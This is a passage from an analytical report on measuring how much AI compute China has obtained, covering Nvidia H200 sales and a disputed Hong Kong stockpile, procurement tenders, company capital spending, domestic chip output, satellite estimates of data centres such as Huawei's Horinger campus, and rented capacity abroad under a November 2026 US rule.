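Shipments made after the quarter ended can't explain the difference. Reuters published the figure less than three weeks later, and to send the missing chips in that time, Nvidia would have had to ship about six times as many as in the whole previous quarter.

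Nvidia might still own the chips, since it would not book a sale until a customer had taken control of them. But that would mean it had moved several billion dollars' worth of inventory to Hong Kong for buyers who could not get import permission. Or middlemen might have bought the chips in other countries, and Nvidia would have booked the revenue there. Such a stockpile would be unlicensed, and it would hold nearly as much compute as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Reuters' sources mentioned indirect routes but described the quantities as small.

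A simpler explanation is that the 600,000 includes chips that customers had ordered or BIS had licensed but Nvidia had not yet delivered. The number is close to the maximum of 655,000 Nvidia chips in the committee's records. That may be a coincidence, but someone could easily have confused chips awaiting Beijing's permission with chips already in a warehouse. Nvidia's revenue is stronger evidence than the stockpile figure, which comes from two unnamed people, because the company is legally liable for its accounts.

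Trade records could settle the question. If 600,000 licensed chips went through the United States, American exports to Hong Kong should have risen by about $16.8 billion, and the government should have collected up to $4.2 billion in duty. Without such a rise, either the chips took another route or most of them were never in Hong Kong. The 50% cap is less helpful because it would require American customers to have received at least 1.2 million H200s, which is quite possible given that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025.

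Prices on the mainland suggest that few chips had got through. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. Demand had grown, so we can't work out the number of chips from the price, but a large influx should have made the servers cheaper. Higher prices on the mainland would also give anyone with H200s in Hong Kong a strong reason to smuggle them across the border, which makes it less likely that 600,000 were being held there.

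If the stockpile is real, Beijing could admit 600,000 H200s to the mainland without any new decision in Washington. That would raise China's usable compute by about a fifth as soon as companies installed them.

### The H20 reopening of 2025

A year earlier, a similar American decision had led to almost no sales. In July 2025 the US government lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. By late August some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had not resumed sales to China, Kress said in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Stock Is ‘Clear Buying Opportunity’*. Nvidia had agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue, but the government had not published a regulation implementing this.

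Kress had thought H20 sales of $2 billion to $5 billion possible for the quarter to October 2025, which would have given China 25,000 to 63,000 H100e. Actual sales were roughly $50 million, or about 600 H100e. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) reports that the Chinese government had banned the H20, citing security risks, and that Nvidia had reportedly stopped making it.

Anyone who treated Kress's range as a forecast would have overestimated H20 sales by a factor of 40 to 100. But ignoring American approvals would have been a mistake in 2026, when Beijing did let Chinese companies buy some of the chips. Although American licences set the maximum in both years, Chinese policy had more influence on how much Nvidia sold.

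This makes Chinese import permission the most useful thing to watch, although Beijing doesn't publish a list of approvals. The first signs of approval in 2026 came in July, from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Sales followed, but outsiders had no figure for them until 17 November, when Kress announced the $2.4 billion and the end of shipments.

### Counting each stage separately

Approvals, exports, revenue and customs entries can all be accurate and still give different totals on the same day. Suppose BIS licenses 20,000 H200s for a Chinese company in April. Nvidia sells and ships 10,000 of them to Hong Kong in August, and the buyer brings 6,000 into the mainland by the end of October. The totals at that point would be:

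| Record | Chips |
|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 |
| American exports | 10,000 |
| Nvidia's revenue | 10,000 (as $280 million) |
| Mainland customs entries | 6,000 |

An analyst measuring how much compute the mainland had gained should count only the 6,000 chips. The 4,000 still in Hong Kong could follow within days if Beijing gave permission, while the 10,000 that Nvidia had not shipped would take longer. Adding the records together would give 46,000 chips, more than twice as many as BIS had licensed.

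Even the revenue and export figures may differ, because a company can ship chips in one quarter and book the sale in the next. The mainland customs figure can also undercount the chips available to Chinese companies, because a company could install its chips in a Hong Kong data centre and use them from the mainland over a network.

Licence records do not cover chips weak enough to export without a licence. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. According to CNA, their combined list price was over $35 billion, almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the October quarter. Some of these cards may never arrive, as happened with much of the Chinese order for 1.3 million H20s in early 2025. If Nvidia does deliver them, the sales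 will not appear in its figure for licensed Hopper products, so analysts would have to look for them in its total revenue from customers headquartered in China.

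## Chinese tenders, capital spending and company filings

Chinese universities, institutes and military units announce what they want to buy and who won the contract, sometimes with the chip model and price. Listed Chinese companies report their capital spending each quarter, and chip makers that sell shares to the public disclose their sales. These records can reveal purchases that foreign export data misses, but most give only plans or sums of money, so an analyst has to estimate the number of chips.

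### Reading a tender

A public purchase can produce up to three kinds of notice.

| Document | What it establishes | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tender notice | the buyer wants the goods and has a budget | whether anyone can supply them |
| Award notice | a named supplier has won the contract | whether the goods arrived |
| Acceptance notice | the buyer has received and checked the goods | where the supplier got them |

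The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese companies on Nvidia's list of partners had won bids to supply military-linked organisations under American sanctions. It warns that awards don't show delivery, and that the records didn't show Nvidia products in every deal. Some tenders asked for Nvidia chips or anything that matched their specifications, so an Nvidia model named in a tender may only indicate the required specifications.

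The best recent example is a record of 21 October 2026 from Northwestern Polytechnical University, a blacklisted university in Xi'an. Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, based on Reuters reporting, says that the university's management school bought two H200s from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology for 874,700 yuan. That is about $65,000 per chip at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, more than twice what Nvidia probably charges. The record lists the model, quantity, price and supplier, but Reuters could not find out where the chips came from. They could have been smuggled chips or licensed chips that someone resold.

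In January 2026 the same university's cybersecurity school rented two servers with eight H200s each, according to The Insider's *Китайские военные университеты закупают запрещенные американские ИИ-чипы Nvidia в обход санкций США*. No Chinese buyer had received a licensed H200 by May, so the date rules out licensed imports, and the servers either held smuggled chips or were outside China. Counting chips from rentals can also overstate the total, because a supplier can rent the same server to several customers in a year.

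Awards for older models such as the A100 and A800 are weaker evidence, because many chips that Chinese companies bought before the bans are now for sale second-hand. Investor.bg's *Китай се е сдобил с наскоро ограничените за внос в страната чипове* reports that in early 2024 Reuters found ten Chinese buyers that had obtained servers with restricted chips after the rules tightened, but couldn't determine whether the sellers had used old stock. The same doubt applies to the Supermicro server with eight A100s that the Harbin Institute of Technology bought in July 2025, a purchase reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*.

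Tender counts measure demand, and a chip shortage could raise them because a unit that fails to find a supplier may publish its tender again. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese military units and academies sought specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for A100s or A800s. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* reports that Bloomberg found at least seven military-linked universities looking for H200s but couldn't tell whether any had obtained them.

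### The C4ADS study

In September 2026 C4ADS published a study of three ways in which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. It found contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 in which universities and research institutes procured at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. It also found trade records of 50 export shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The third part of the study concerns Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

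The university purchases often went through small regional resellers, and the chips were often a minor item in a large order. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) gives four sample records, which vary a lot in quality. A state telecommunications institute awarded a contract for four A100s. Peking University's contract covers an Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server, but names no accelerator. Minzu University of China awarded a contract for a "facial recognition server" without stating the model. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract. It is unclear whether the 56 chips include those 12. If they do, more than a fifth of the total are chips the university had only requested.

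One trader may account for most of the shipment total. Tom's Hardware reports that Profit New Limited, a Hong Kong importer, traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the American government restricted the H20. If the $13.4 million includes that trade, the trade makes up about two-thirds of three years of shipments. Some of the chips had travelled from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has chip-testing plants, so that leg could have been legitimate.

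C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the amount of diversion, because it searched a short period and counted only chips that the documents named. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 480,000 H100e of chips were smuggled in 2025, or about 260,000 in six and a half months. Even if all 56 chips were H100s, C4ADS found only about one in every 4,600. Most of the rest probably went to private companies, which don't have to publish their purchases.

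Investigators also find more chips when they search more. C4ADS (2024) reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents and found 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the investigation covered several years and uncovered $6.48 million of chips. Comparing the totals from 2024 and 2026 therefore can't show whether purchases rose or fell.

Award prices may be more useful than counts, since an influx should lower them as well as dealers' asking prices. According to The Insider, Shenzhen University paid 769,800 yuan for three H100s in September 2026, or about 257,000 yuan each, a price analysts can compare with later awards. An award for a chip model that nobody in China had bought before would also be good evidence of a new supply route, even if it covered only two chips.

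### The Xinjiang and Qinghai plans

In a July 2025 investigation, Bloomberg reporters used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to trace 39 data centres that local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai had approved in the last quarter of 2024. The developers planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s. About 70% of them, or some 80,500 chips, would go to a single site, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

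Bloomberg confirmed that a data centre was under construction outside Yiwu, a county in the Xinjiang desert. KrASIA's *China plans vast AI buildout in Xinjiang* (2025) notes that Bloomberg could not confirm that the developers had the chips, and that the documents did not explain how they would get them. American officials doubted that China could obtain so many restricted chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, although The Decoder reports that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS regarded smuggling itself as an established fact.

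Some coverage still reported the plans as purchases. The approvals don't support Asia Business Daily's headline, *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, because a developer can get approval for a building without owning any chips. The table compares the plans with other figures, using ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e as China's total.

| Evidence | Approximate H100e | Share of China's total |
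|---|---|---|
| University purchases found by C4ADS | at most 56 | 0.002% |
| Shipments found by C4ADS, at $30,000 per chip | 450 | 0.02% |
| Xinjiang and Qinghai plans | 115,000 | 4% |
| All smuggling through 2025, Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 24% |

The developers would have needed 72% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024, or 24% of the 2025 amount. China could have had that many chips, but it seems unlikely that remote desert sites obtained such a large share while the big internet companies were also short of them. The plans are good evidence that developers expected to find restricted chips, but very weak evidence that 115,000 chips arrived.

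### Capital spending by the large companies

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and land. The largest Chinese buyers of AI chips are internet companies, so a jump in their capex could be an early sign of an influx.

Tencent's capital spending has jumped more than any other company's. It spent 81.4 billion yuan ($12.1 billion) in the September quarter of 2026, up from 52.8 billion the quarter before, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. Tencent (2025) reported 13.0 billion for the same quarter a year earlier. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports that the company expects to keep spending at about the current rate through 2027 and to spend less from 2028.

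Alibaba's capex rose 60% over the year to 50.5 billion yuan, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. UDN's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元* (2026) reports an industry expectation that Baidu's capex will be 40 billion yuan in 2026. Baidu (2026) reported that its revenue from renting out AI chips was 43% higher in the September quarter than in the previous quarter. The increase could come from new chips, but Baidu could also have raised its prices or rented out chips it used to keep for itself.

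ByteDance is privately owned, and the figures for its spending come from unnamed people. Its reported budget for 2026 started at 160 billion yuan. By May it exceeded 200 billion, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). Later in the year, The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026) put it at 400 to 500 billion yuan (the title's figure is in Singapore dollars). Spending in 2025 is also uncertain. Tech Digest's *TikTok parent company targets $23 billion AI spend* (2026) describes the original 2026 budget of $23 billion as a significant increase on 2025, but the Straits Times article says ByteDance had already spent about $25 billion in 2025. The reports may define capex differently.

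### From yuan to chips

To estimate imported chips from capex, an analyst needs three more numbers:

imported chips = capex × share spent on AI processors × foreign share of that spending ÷ price per chip

Companies rarely publish how much of their capital spending goes to processors, how much of that goes to foreign chips, or what they pay per chip. Tech Digest reports that ByteDance meant to spend about half of its original budget on processors. UDN reports that 70% of Alibaba's chip spending goes to domestic products. Applying both shares to Alibaba's capital spending in its latest quarter gives 7.6 billion yuan for foreign chips. That would buy about 40,000 H200s at $28,000 each, but only 10,000 at the late-October asking price in China of about 750,000 yuan per chip.

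| Foreign share of Alibaba's chip spending | H200s at $28,000 each | H200s at 750,000 yuan each |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 134,000 | 34,000 |

The highest result is 13 times the lowest, and the table doesn't even vary the share spent on processors.

Tencent and Alibaba together spent about $19.7 billion in the September quarter. If half of that went on processors, they bought $9.8 billion of them. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to all of China in the quarter to 25 October, so those chips could make up at most about a quarter of the two companies' processor spending. The rest could be domestic chips, unlicensed chips, unrestricted graphics cards or hardware for data centres abroad. Tencent's sixfold increase in spending is therefore a very poor guide to the growth in Nvidia imports.

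Other costs weaken the inference further. Feng attributes part of ByteDance's higher budget to more expensive memory chips, which raise spending without adding accelerators. Land and buildings are paid for from the same budget, often long before the servers arrive. Chips bought for ByteDance's overseas sites never enter China, and those sites include a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*.

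Rented chips cause the opposite error, because companies usually don't include rent in capex. Tencent's accounts suggest how large this omission can be. Its free cash flow in the September quarter was negative 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been positive 16.9 billion without its advance payments for computing power, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). The advance payments were therefore about 86 billion yuan, more than Tencent's capex. Tencent counted them in its operating cash flow, which normally includes rent but not equipment purchases, so much of the money was probably for rented compute. The payments show that Tencent expected more compute, but not when it would arrive or in which country.

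### When managers blame chip supply

Low spending can also be informative if a company wants chips and can't get them. Tencent's capex fell 24% in the September quarter of 2025, and around the same time the company complained of a chip shortage. The Business Times reports that Tencent was explaining slow growth in its cloud business, which had to give up chips for internal use. The shortage plausibly held down capex too, but this is an inference from the timing.

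Alibaba was also short of computing power that autumn, although it had spent 120 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 12 months. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that it couldn't install servers fast enough to meet demand and that even chips three to five years old were fully in use, according to ServerNews' *Сословное право доступа*. High capital spending can therefore coincide with a severe shortage.

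The clearest case of managers linking lower spending to chip supply came in November 2026, after the American rule on remote access. HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力* reports Wu as saying that Alibaba might reduce its capex and its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. He expected 2027 and 2028 to be the tightest years for compute in China. Tencent said that its next model would take longer to train because of the same restrictions, but did not lower its spending forecast. Because the two companies gave different capex guidance under the same rule, their comments about shortages are more useful than their spending totals. If such complaints suddenly stopped without a matching rise in domestic chip output, that would be a reason to look for imported chips.

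### Counting chips made in China

Analysts have to subtract domestic output from any estimate of new Chinese compute before counting the rest as imports. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had supplied about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. The H100e per chip in the table is calculated from ChinaTalk's totals.

| Maker | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
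| Huawei, Ascend 910B and 910C | 1,250,000 | 0.56 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 0.15 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 0.26 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 0.17 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 0.13 | 25,800 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 0.19 | 36,700 |

Annual reports and the prospectuses that companies publish before selling shares can improve these counts. If a company discloses how many chips it sold, the analyst can multiply that number by the H100e per chip, but if it discloses only revenue, the analyst must first estimate an average price, as with Nvidia. Inventory also matters because chips in the maker's warehouse count as production but don't add to the compute that customers can use.

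Such filings cover the smaller part of the domestic total. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei supplies 78% of domestic H100e, though Huawei's output is disputed. The other makers sold about 1.2 million chips, equal to only 204,000 H100e. Hundreds of thousands of domestic chips reported in a headline may therefore provide much less compute than the same number of H200s.

T-Head would be the most valuable addition. It makes about a third of the non-Huawei total, and The Straits Times reports that it confidentially filed for a Hong Kong listing in November 2026. Alibaba's group accounts leave out sales between its own units, so they don't show how many chips T-Head sells to Alibaba's cloud business. A public prospectus should report those as sales to a related company.

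ChinaTalk's figures for several smaller chipmakers stop around June 2025. An analyst who subtracted them from an estimate of China's total compute in late 2026 would mistake more than a year of those chipmakers' sales for imports. The uncertainty about Huawei is a bigger problem. ChinaTalk's range for domestic output is 540,000 H100e wide, which is more than its estimate of all the foreign compute China has bought legally.

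Domestic supply should also grow soon. Baidu expects its Kunlunxin M100 to be ready for volume production by the end of 2026, and Alibaba plans to mass-produce two new T-Head chips in 2027 and 2028. Wu expects Alibaba to train its models mainly on T-Head chips in those years. If he is right, rising capital spending at Alibaba will be even weaker evidence of imports than it was in 2026.

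## Locating data centres in China and rented capacity abroad

Spending figures and tenders give little idea of where Chinese companies keep their chips, but a large cluster is hard to hide. It uses a lot of electricity and gives off nearly all of it as heat, and most of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. If analysts know whose chips are inside, they can use these images to estimate a big data centre's computing capacity to within a factor of about two. Capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad is much harder to measure, because a picture of a data centre in Malaysia doesn't show who its customers are.

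### From cooling equipment to chips

For its public directory of large AI data centres, Epoch AI looks for candidates in company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts. It then studies each site using commercial satellite images and any permits or company statements it can find.

The cooling equipment limits how much power the chips can draw. Analysts identify the chillers and cooling towers in the images, measure them and estimate how much heat they can remove. Substations and backup generators offer a check, because the operator has to size them for roughly the same load. The last step is to turn power into chips:

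chips = site power ÷ (power per chip with its server share × overhead)

The power per chip includes a share of the server's processors, memory and network cards. Overhead is a site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment (IT power). A typical value is 1.3, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

Two Epoch AI estimates give realistic values for power per chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the IT power of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch AI's chip count there as about 113,000, which works out at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100e for the world's largest AI data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee. That is about 445,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at 2.1 kilowatts each. The table applies these values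 to an imaginary site that draws 100 megawatts in total.

| | Huawei, mostly Ascend 910C | Nvidia Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| IT power (100 megawatts ÷ 1.3) | 77 megawatts | 77 megawatts |
| IT power per chip | 1.5 kilowatts | 2.1 kilowatts |
| Chips | 51,000 | 37,000 |
| H100e per chip | 0.72 | 2.5 |
| Total H100e | 37,000 | 92,000 |

The estimate depends much more on the type of chip than on the overhead. Getting the chip wrong changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5, whereas an overhead of 1.15 instead of 1.3 would let the site hold 13% more chips.

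Images of cooling equipment show how many chips a site could hold, so they are better for refuting a claim than for confirming one. When Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI found cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Analysts could test the Xinjiang and Qinghai plans in the same way. The largest site was supposed to get about 80,500 H100s and H200s, which would need about 120 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. If the finished site had cooling for only 30 megawatts, at least three-quarters of those chips would have to be elsewhere or never have been obtained.

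### Huawei's Horinger campus

The most detailed public study of a Chinese AI data centre is Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Huawei's campus in the Horinger New Area, near Hohhot. Cottier and Bye (2026) give a condensed version in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, where they call the campus one of the largest data centres in China by AI computing capacity. Xataka reports that the study's satellite images came from the European Union's Sentinel satellites and the American company Vantor.

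Epoch AI tracked the campus building by building. Of its three zones, the West and South Zones have enough cooling to suggest AI work, but the North Zone does not.

| Date | Evidence | Total IT power, megawatts | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans turning | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans turning, cars parked in front | 87 | 41,000 |
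| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans turning | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | local government notice about Building 2 | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 under construction in August 2026 | 351 | 141,000 |

Satellite images can show that a fan is turning because the satellite records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so the moving blades leave coloured streaks. Water vapour above a cooling tower is another sign that a building is running. In March 2026 Epoch AI saw vapour above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which had its cooling towers but still had a crane over it. Epoch AI therefore left Building 4 out of the total until May.

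To work out how many chips these buildings hold, Epoch AI first estimated that the cooling on four of them (1, 2, 4 and 5) could support 286 megawatts of IT power. It multiplied this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, to get about 216 megawatts for the four buildings, or 170 for the three that were running in August. Epoch AI then inferred the mix of chips from its estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to 81,000 H100e. The chips could in theory be doing other work, but Cottier and Bye cite Huawei documents that describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

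The directory entry gives no error range for the 81,000, but a rough one can be calculated from its inputs. According to Xataka, the substation suggests a capacity of 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230. Scaling the estimate to those capacities gives 86,000 and 65,000 H100e. The share of racks in use adds more uncertainty. The estimate uses 76%, which is an average for the whole area, and Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier. The three buildings would hold 107,000 H100e with every rack in use and 53,000 with half in use. If both inputs were wrong in the same direction, the total could be anywhere from 43,000 to 113,000.

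Epoch AI's main conclusion holds despite these errors. At 81,000 H100e, Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's compute, and the rough range corresponds to 4 to 10%. But it has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power. The rest of the compute gap comes from the chips, since Nvidia's latest do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of electricity as Huawei's, according to an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Xataka cites. Comparing the two sites by power alone would therefore understate Colossus 2's lead in compute by a factor of about 2.5.

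The forecasts are less certain. For Building 2, Epoch AI took the date of a September completion filing and added three months for installing servers. For Building 6, it averaged the roughly two years that earlier Horinger buildings took to construct and the estimated 550 days for a similar building on Huawei's campus in Wuhu. Even within one company's campus, growth in power can be a poor guide to growth in compute. Building 6 would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, because Epoch AI counts the newer chip it expects there, the Ascend 950DT, as about half an H100.

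If the forecast is right, Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,824,000 a year earlier. Even if Colossus 2 stopped growing then, Horinger would have less than 8% of its compute. One unconfirmed report describes a second phase at Horinger with up to 50 buildings in total.

### What the images leave out

Satellite images can't show which chips are inside a building. If Huawei's 170 megawatts at Horinger powered Nvidia Blackwells instead of Ascends, the site would hold about 200,000 H100e and look the same from above. Huawei probably fills its own data centre with its own chips, but that is much less certain for a telecoms operator or an internet company, which might use any chips it can get. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that investigators recently discovered Nvidia B300s,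 a restricted Blackwell model, in a data centre used by China Telecom.

This is a serious weakness for detecting a sudden influx, because new chips don't always need new buildings. If a quarter of Horinger's racks are empty, the three running buildings have room for another 54 megawatts of servers. Filling those racks with Blackwells would add about 63,000 H100e without any new cooling towers. Replacing old chips with better ones would be just as hard to see.

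Turning fans show that something inside is producing heat, but not how heavily the chips are being used or for what. Each image also shows the site at only one moment. Epoch AI's timeline for Horinger has no entry between June 2025 and March 2026, and the site's estimated compute doubled in the three months between the May and August 2026 images. "August 2026" in the table therefore means that Building 5 started up before the August image. Epoch AI (2026) also warns that a data centre may run many jobs at once or serve several users, so a large site does not imply a large training run.

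The biggest gap in coverage is small sites. Epoch AI says that data centres using less than 100 megawatts are harder to find, and that together they may use a significant amount of power. An influx of 250,000 H100e in Blackwell chips would need about 270 megawatts, which could be split across six sites of 45 megawatts without any of them standing out. Horinger is one of China's largest AI sites but holds only about 3% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China can use, so most of the country's compute must be in places that nobody has studied as closely.

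### Uneven coverage of American and Chinese sites

Most of the data centres in Epoch AI's directory are in the United States. To keep the directory balanced, Epoch AI accepts smaller sites in other countries, so a Chinese data centre can qualify when an American one of the same size would not. Chinese sites are probably also easier to miss, because fewer documents about them reach outside researchers. The lower size threshold raises China's apparent share while the missed sites reduce it, and it is unclear which effect is stronger. Comparing the countries' totals in the directory is therefore a bad way to measure the gap between them.

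The estimates for individual sites also differ in quality. Those for Colossus 1 and 2 are more reliable, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, because the owner disclosed the types and numbers of chips. Epoch AI also had drone pictures of Colossus 2. For Horinger, it had to infer the chips from Huawei's sales, and its information about Building 2 came from a local government announcement.

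Satellite images are useful even in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications are not enough by themselves, and that images provide independent verification. The most useful way to detect an influx with images would probably be to photograph a fixed list of Chinese sites every month or two. A change at those sites would be useful evidence even if the list left out most of the country's capacity.

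### Why rented chips never appear in China's imports

When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the servers stay there, so only Malaysia records an import. The rent doesn't appear in customs tables, because it pays for a service and the tables cover only goods.

American rules encouraged Chinese companies to rent chips abroad from foreign owners rather than own them there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026)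 confirms, and BIS refuses such licences by default. A search for Chinese-owned data centres in Southeast Asia will therefore miss much of the compute that Chinese companies use there.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1,026,000 H100e remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is almost as much compute as Colossus 2 has, and more than ChinaTalk's estimate for any of the other three routes. It is also ChinaTalk's least certain estimate, which it calls "the mother of all uncertainties".

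ChinaTalk got this figure from another Monte Carlo simulation, based on projects that reporters or researchers had already found. Among these, the largest source of uncertainty is a computing cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The simulation uses narrow ranges for a few sites with confirmed chip counts, such as those used by the Chinese company INF Tech, and wide ranges for rentals in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then scales up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

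That multiplier is largely guesswork, and the result depends heavily on it. If the known projects hold 700,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.5 gives 1.05 million and a multiplier of 2 gives 1.4 million. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. ChinaTalk regards "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, as the least understood part of the market.

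Malaysia's imports provide a partial check on ChinaTalk's estimate. Taiwan sent Malaysia $11.3 billion of computers between January 2024 and April 2025. If all of them were AI servers, they contained 320,000 to 555,000 H100e at the server prices from the customs cases. Even if Chinese companies had rented every server, the total would be below the low end of ChinaTalk's range and only about a third to a half of its median. Later shipments and capacity in other countries could make up the difference, so the estimate is still possible.

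Analysts could also search by power capacity. A million H100e in Blackwell chips would need about 1.1 gigawatts, including cooling. Analysts would probably find that much data-centre capacity in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, but they would not know how much of it served Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia told data-centre operators in November 2026 that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. It is unclear whether operators follow this instruction. If they do, Chinese customers could use at most 49% of a site, or 45,000 of the 92,000 H100e in a 100-megawatt site full of Blackwells, which is an upper limit rather than an estimate of actual use.

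### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to knowingly supply data centres that rent more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute to companies from restricted states. That is equivalent to roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. BIS will decide applications case by case under the rule's official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

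The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts renting that much compute to Chinese companies after it receives the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, or they "face future export restrictions". The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose which products or videos to show people.

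It is hard to predict how much of the existing rental business will survive. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority to regulate such services, noting that the agency had supported a bill that would have given it this power. Yet BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited exporting chips to third countries to rent them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Operators therefore have a reason to keep quiet about their old contracts, which might now count as violations.

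The rule will produce a lot of information, but almost all of it will go to the government or stay in company files. When BIS announced the rule, it gave no estimate of how much compute is involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Within a few months, BIS should be much better able to estimate the amount from three kinds of record.

| Record | What it could show | Who will have it |
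|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | BIS |
| Customer checks | whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners | exporters and data centres |
| Reports on exempt shipments | advanced chips sent to American companies in five higher-risk countries | BIS |

The exempt shipments could be the most informative. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need the new licences for Malaysia and the other four countries if BIS receives the required reports. Katten says the American recipients must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter reports. Either way, the reports should cover new chips for Oracle in Johor, the site that adds most to the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate. They might not show how many of those chips ByteDance uses, and ByteDance could keep renting some for its recommender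 systems without a licence.

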